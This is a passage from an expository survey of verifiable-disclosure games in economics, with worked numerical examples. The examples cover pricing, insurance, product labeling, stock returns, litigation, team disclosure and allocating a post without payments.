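Ali, Lewis and Vasserman allow only messages without gaps. With such messages and uniform values, the ranges above give buyers the highest average surplus possible in equilibrium. We can improve on them by using a message with a gap:

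- Buyers with values from 0.3 to 0.5 or from 0.9 to 1 send one message, which names both ranges.
- Buyers with values from 0.5 to 0.9 send another.
- Buyers with values below 0.3 say whether they are between 0.15 and 0.3, between 0.075 and 0.15, and so on.

After the first message, the seller can charge 0.3 and sell to everyone in the group, which is 30% of all buyers, or charge 0.9 and sell to the 10% at the top. Either price earns 0.09 and no other price earns more, so the seller is willing to charge 0.3. Buyers in the second group pay 0.5. Nobody pays more than 0.5, and the average price is 0.32, which leaves buyers a surplus of 0.18.

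Ali, Kleiner and Zhang allow any closed set as a message and find that equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any division in which the buyer gets at least 0, the seller gets at least 1/4 and the two together get at most 1/2.

| | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Every buyer proves the exact value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ranges without gaps | 0.167 | 0.333 |
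| The example with a gap | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| The limit of what buyers can get | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found the same set of divisions in 2015 for information design. But a designer would need to know each buyer's value, and Bergemann and Morris later acknowledged that buyers would have no incentive to report it truthfully. With verifiable messages, buyers can give the information directly to the seller. Cheap talk would not work, because every buyer would send whichever message led to the lowest price, and the seller would keep charging 1/2.

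Disclosure can therefore help buyers in this model, but it doesn't have to. Truth-leaning narrows the possible outcomes a little. A buyer who would otherwise not buy loses nothing by proving the exact value and paying it, so even a tiny bonus for honesty leads to a sale. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that every beneficial trade takes place in truth-leaning equilibria, but that buyers' surplus can still be anywhere from zero to almost 1/4.

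The best arrangement for buyers on average can also hurt some of them. In an example from Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, buyers value the product at 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with probabilities of slightly under 1/2, slightly over 1/3 and exactly 1/6. Without disclosure, the seller charges 2/3. If buyers with a value of 1 identify themselves and the other two groups pool, the seller charges them 1 and everyone else 1/3, so the average price is 4/9. If the two higher groups pool instead, the average price is about 1/2, but buyers with a value of 1 prefer this because they pay 2/3 and keep some surplus.

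### Playing one store off against another

With two competing sellers, buyers can gain even if they can only prove everything or nothing. Suppose two stores with no costs stand at opposite ends of a street that runs from −1 to 1. The buyer's location on it is uniformly distributed, and travel costs the buyer 1 per unit of distance. If the stores know nothing about the buyer's location, each charges 2.

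Now suppose the buyer can prove their exact location to either store without the other finding out. In the equilibrium that Ali, Lewis and Vasserman construct, a buyer at 0.8 proves their location only to the far store, at −1. That store can win this buyer only with a very low price, so it charges 0. The near store infers from the buyer's silence that the location is between 0.5 and 1, and charges 1. Including travel, the buyer spends 1.2, compared with 2.2 without disclosure.

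A buyer at 0.2 tells both stores. The far one again charges 0, and the near one charges 0.4, the highest price at which the buyer will still shop there. Averaged over all locations, the price buyers pay falls from 2 to 0.75.

These results bear on privacy rules that let people accept or refuse tracking, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In the model, this choice helps consumers in a competitive market if they can make it separately for each firm. It doesn't help consumers who face a monopolist, because they need to be able to reveal only part of their data. In both markets, consumers also have to coordinate on a good equilibrium, perhaps with help from an intermediary that certifies ranges.

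### Insurance and policy negotiations

A legislator who can veto a policy is in almost the same position as the monopolist's customer. The highest policy she will accept corresponds to the most the customer will pay, and the same halving ranges keep the proposer from pushing her to that limit. But unlike the customer, who always wants a lower price, she also wants the policy to move some distance from the status quo.

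In Ali, Kleiner and Zhang's insurance application, the customer knows her own risk of a loss, and a single insurer decides which contracts to offer. If she proves her exact risk, the insurer will charge the most she is willing to pay. After an unexpected message, a skeptical insurer assumes the highest risk the message allows and sets a premium that customers with lower risks would refuse. She therefore gains nothing from sending such a message, and many disclosure patterns are possible in equilibrium.

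In 2008, the United States prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on the results of genetic tests. One argument for such a ban is that if customers are allowed to disclose their results, they will end up having to. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that this can happen, and that customers are then worse off than under a ban. But if customers can make partial statements, such as "my result is one of these three", other equilibria bring them close to their best possible outcome. The case for a ban thus depends on which equilibrium would arise without it. The model leaves out competition between insurers and the cost of being tested.

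### Products that suit some customers better than others

A firm that sets its own price gains by proving that its product is better than average, but it may gain nothing by proving that the product suits some people and not others.

Suppose a new drink is equally likely to be sweet or dry. Half of consumers would pay $10 for a sweet drink and $4 for a dry one, and the other half would pay the reverse. If the firm does not say which kind it is, every consumer expects a value of $7, so the firm can charge $7 and sell to everyone. If the firm labels the drink "sweet", it can sell to half of consumers at $10 or to all of them at $4, so it earns at most $5 per consumer. The same is true of a dry drink, so both kinds of firm earn more by staying silent, even though proof is free.

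This fits Koessler and Renault's condition for an equilibrium, which is that every type of firm earns at least its full-disclosure profit. They also show that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when tastes are independent of the product's characteristics, as they are here. Consumers might assume, for example, that any unlabeled drink is sweet, so the firm could earn at most $5 without a label. Koessler and Renault identify which relationships between products and tastes make full disclosure the only outcome, whatever the firm's production costs and the players' initial beliefs.

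A law requiring labels would help nobody in this example. Consumers have no surplus on average with or without a label, and the firm would lose $2 per consumer because half of them would stop buying.

Hotz and Xiao, in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, find a similar failure of unraveling for differentiated products with several attributes. For some patterns of consumer tastes, a firm may hide its quality, whether high or low, even when disclosure is free. It may do so because information can make consumers more sensitive to price.

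### How silence affects a stock price

In finance, the sender is usually a manager and the receiver is the stock market, which sets the share price equal to the firm's expected value. In *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, Shin (2003) uses a disclosure game to predict how prices move over time. The firm has several projects that each succeed or fail, and the manager may receive evidence about each one in any period. In equilibrium, the manager reports every success immediately and never reports a failure.

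For example, a firm has one project that is equally likely to succeed and be worth 100 or to fail and be worth 20, so the firm's initial price is 60. In each period, the manager has a 50% chance of receiving proof of the result. After one silent period, the probability of success is (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3, so the price falls to about 46.7.

| | Price before the period | Rise if the manager reports a success |
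|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Period 2, after one silent period | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Period 3, after two silent periods | 36 | 64 |

If the law required the manager to report everything, silence would mean only that no evidence had arrived. The price would stay at 60 until a report came, and a success would always raise it by 40. When disclosure is voluntary, silence lowers the price, so a success reported later raises it by more than 40.

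When firms have several projects, voluntary disclosure also links a firm's price to uncertainty about its value. Firms disclose only their successes, so the lower a firm's price, the more of its projects remain unresolved. Under compulsory disclosure, the value of a firm with five proven failures would be no more uncertain than that of a firm with five proven successes. Shin therefore predicts that returns vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one.

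Ben-Porath and colleagues report that the evidence Shin discusses fits voluntary disclosure better than compulsory disclosure. But the pattern in returns is weak evidence by itself, because a firm with debt also becomes riskier for shareholders when its value falls.

### Managers who choose what they will have to report

Shin takes the firm's projects as given. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017), the manager secretly picks a project and then receives proof of its outcome with probability q. In the simplest version, the manager cares only about the share price before the outcome becomes public.

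Suppose one project is worth 4 for certain and the other is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The safe project is better, since the risky one is worth only 3 on average. But choosing the safe project for certain is not an equilibrium. If the market expected the manager to do that, it would price a silent firm at 4. A manager who secretly switched to the risky project could then show a 6 and hide a 0, for an average price of 4 + q.

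The market anticipates this. If q is at most 1/2, the manager always chooses the risky project in equilibrium, and the average price is 3. If q is higher, the manager chooses it with probability 2(1 − q), and the average price is 2 + 2q. The problem disappears as q approaches 1, because a manager who almost always has proof cannot easily hide a failure.

The manager does not fool anyone on average and would be better off without control over disclosure. This problem differs from the usual conflict between managers and owners because the manager may want exactly what current shareholders want.

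Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if outcomes cannot be negative, the manager's equilibrium payoff is at least half of what the best project would give, and can be arbitrarily close to half. The only exception is the degenerate case where nothing the manager does affects the payoff. Suppose a risky project pays 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, a safe one pays 1.8, and q is also 10%. If the market expects the risky project, it prices a silent firm at about 0.91. Switching to the safe project would give the manager 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 1.8, which is just under 1. The risky project gives 1, so the manager keeps it, even though the safe one is worth 80% more.

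The guarantee improves if the manager also cares about the true value. If the manager puts a weight of α on the true value and 1 − α on the early share price, the worst possible ratio of the manager's payoff to the best payoff is (1 + √α)/2. With α = 1/4, the manager gets at least 75% of the best payoff.

#### When an opponent can disclose too

The same model applies to a politician who chooses a policy and faces reelection before its results are widely known. A challenger may also have evidence, and will publish only the bad news.

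Suppose only the challenger can get proof, with probability 1/2, and the incumbent cares only about what voters believe. A safe policy is worth 4 to voters, and a bold one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If voters expected the bold policy, they would take the challenger's silence as a good sign and value the policy at about 6.7. An incumbent who secretly chose the safe policy would then get 6.7 when the challenger has no proof and 4 otherwise. That averages 5.3, more than the 5 from the bold policy, so the incumbent would switch. Choosing the safe policy is an equilibrium, although the bold one is better for voters on average.

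If the incumbent and the challenger are equally likely to have proof, the two distortions cancel out and the incumbent chooses the policy with the highest average value. A well-informed opposition can therefore improve policy even if everything it publishes is one-sided. But an opposition that is better informed than the government makes the government too cautious.

In other political applications, the sender has no influence over the state. An expert may choose which facts to show a voter, as in Shishkin and colleagues' example of a bill, an amended version and the status quo. Titova and Zhang note that in many applications the receiver has only two options, such as a regulator who approves or rejects a drug, or an employer who decides whether to hire a school's graduates. If there is a continuum of states in such a case, a theorist can assume verifiable messages instead of commitment without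 changing the sender's best payoff.

### When rivalry brings out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts found that a skeptical and well-informed judge may not need to hear from both sides, although courts do so and a common defense of the practice is that each side will reveal what the other hides. They also found that rivalry can help a judge who lacks these strengths, notably when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

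Suppose the damage in a lawsuit is $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, all equally likely, and both lawyers know the amount and can prove any true statement about it. The judge is naive and awards the average of the amounts that nobody has ruled out. If the true damage is $20,000, the plaintiff's lawyer will prove that it is at least $20,000. The judge would then award $25,000, so the defendant's lawyer will prove that it is at most $20,000. Only the true amount remains, and the judge awards it without having to consider either lawyer's motives.

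A second lawyer for the plaintiff would leave the award at $25,000, because both lawyers would prove that the damage was at least $20,000. The number of informed parties matters less than whether, for each wrong answer, at least one party wants to rule it out.

Lawyers do not need such complete evidence if they speak in the right order. In the example based on Lipman and Seppi's 1995 article, the judge believes the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant's lawyer refutes it, and a single document that rules out one wrong amount is enough to keep the plaintiff honest. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this judge does not need to know what the lawyers want, or even which amounts are possible. A judge who relied on skepticism would need to know both to work out which interpretation of a vague statement is worst for the lawyer who made it.

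The procedure works only if the defendant's lawyer wants to refute false claims. If an insurer were paying and the two sides had secretly agreed to share the money, an inflated claim would stand.

#### Colleagues who can block disclosure

Several senders can also reveal less than one sender would. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Onuchic and Ramos in which a team decides whether to disclose its members' results, and any member can block disclosure. The receiver wants to estimate each member's ability, and each member wants a high estimate.

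Suppose a team has two members whose abilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One equilibrium has full disclosure. In another, the team discloses only if both abilities are above (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, which happens about 38% of the time. If the team stays silent, the receiver estimates each member's ability at about 0.38, because a strong member may have a weaker colleague who refused to disclose. Like missing evidence, the colleague's veto means that silence need not indicate low ability, which benefits weak members.

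### Giving out one post without payments

A dean has to decide which department gets the one new post. Every department wants it, and the dean wants it to go where it is worth most. The dean cannot auction the post, so cannot learn its value from what departments would pay, and cheap talk fails because every department would claim the highest value. The dean can tell the departments apart only by evidence. A regional government choosing a city for a new hospital has the same problem.

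Each department may or may not have proof of its value. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman analyzed this problem in their 2019 article on mechanisms with evidence, and their later survey describes the best rule. The dean calculates each department's expected value if it stays silent, as in the market where some sellers had no certificate. The department with the highest expected value is favored. It gets the post unless another department proves a value above the favored department's expected value, in which case the post goes to the department that proves the highest value.

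Suppose the post's value is uniform between 0 and 1 in both history and physics, but history has proof half the time and physics has it 99% of the time. The expected value after silence is 0.414 for history and about 0.09 for physics, because history's silence is weaker evidence of a low value. History is therefore the favored department, and physics has to prove a value above 0.414 to have a chance. Even so, history gets the post only about 50.5% of the time, so in this case being favored does little more than make up for having less proof.

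Each department can decide what to show without guessing what the others will do. It shows its evidence if its value is above what the dean would assume from silence, and hides it otherwise. The dean does not need to commit to the rule, because the department it picks, either the favored one or the one with the highest proven value, is where the post seems most valuable after the dean sees the evidence.

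Commitment does matter if the departments have no evidence and the dean has to pay to check their claims. Ben-Porath and colleagues found in 2014 that the best rule again has a favored department and a threshold. If another department claims a value above the threshold, the dean checks the highest claim and gives that department the post if the claim is true. Departments report honestly under this rule, so the dean expects every check to confirm the claim and would rather skip it to save money. If the departments knew the dean could skip the check, they would all exaggerate.
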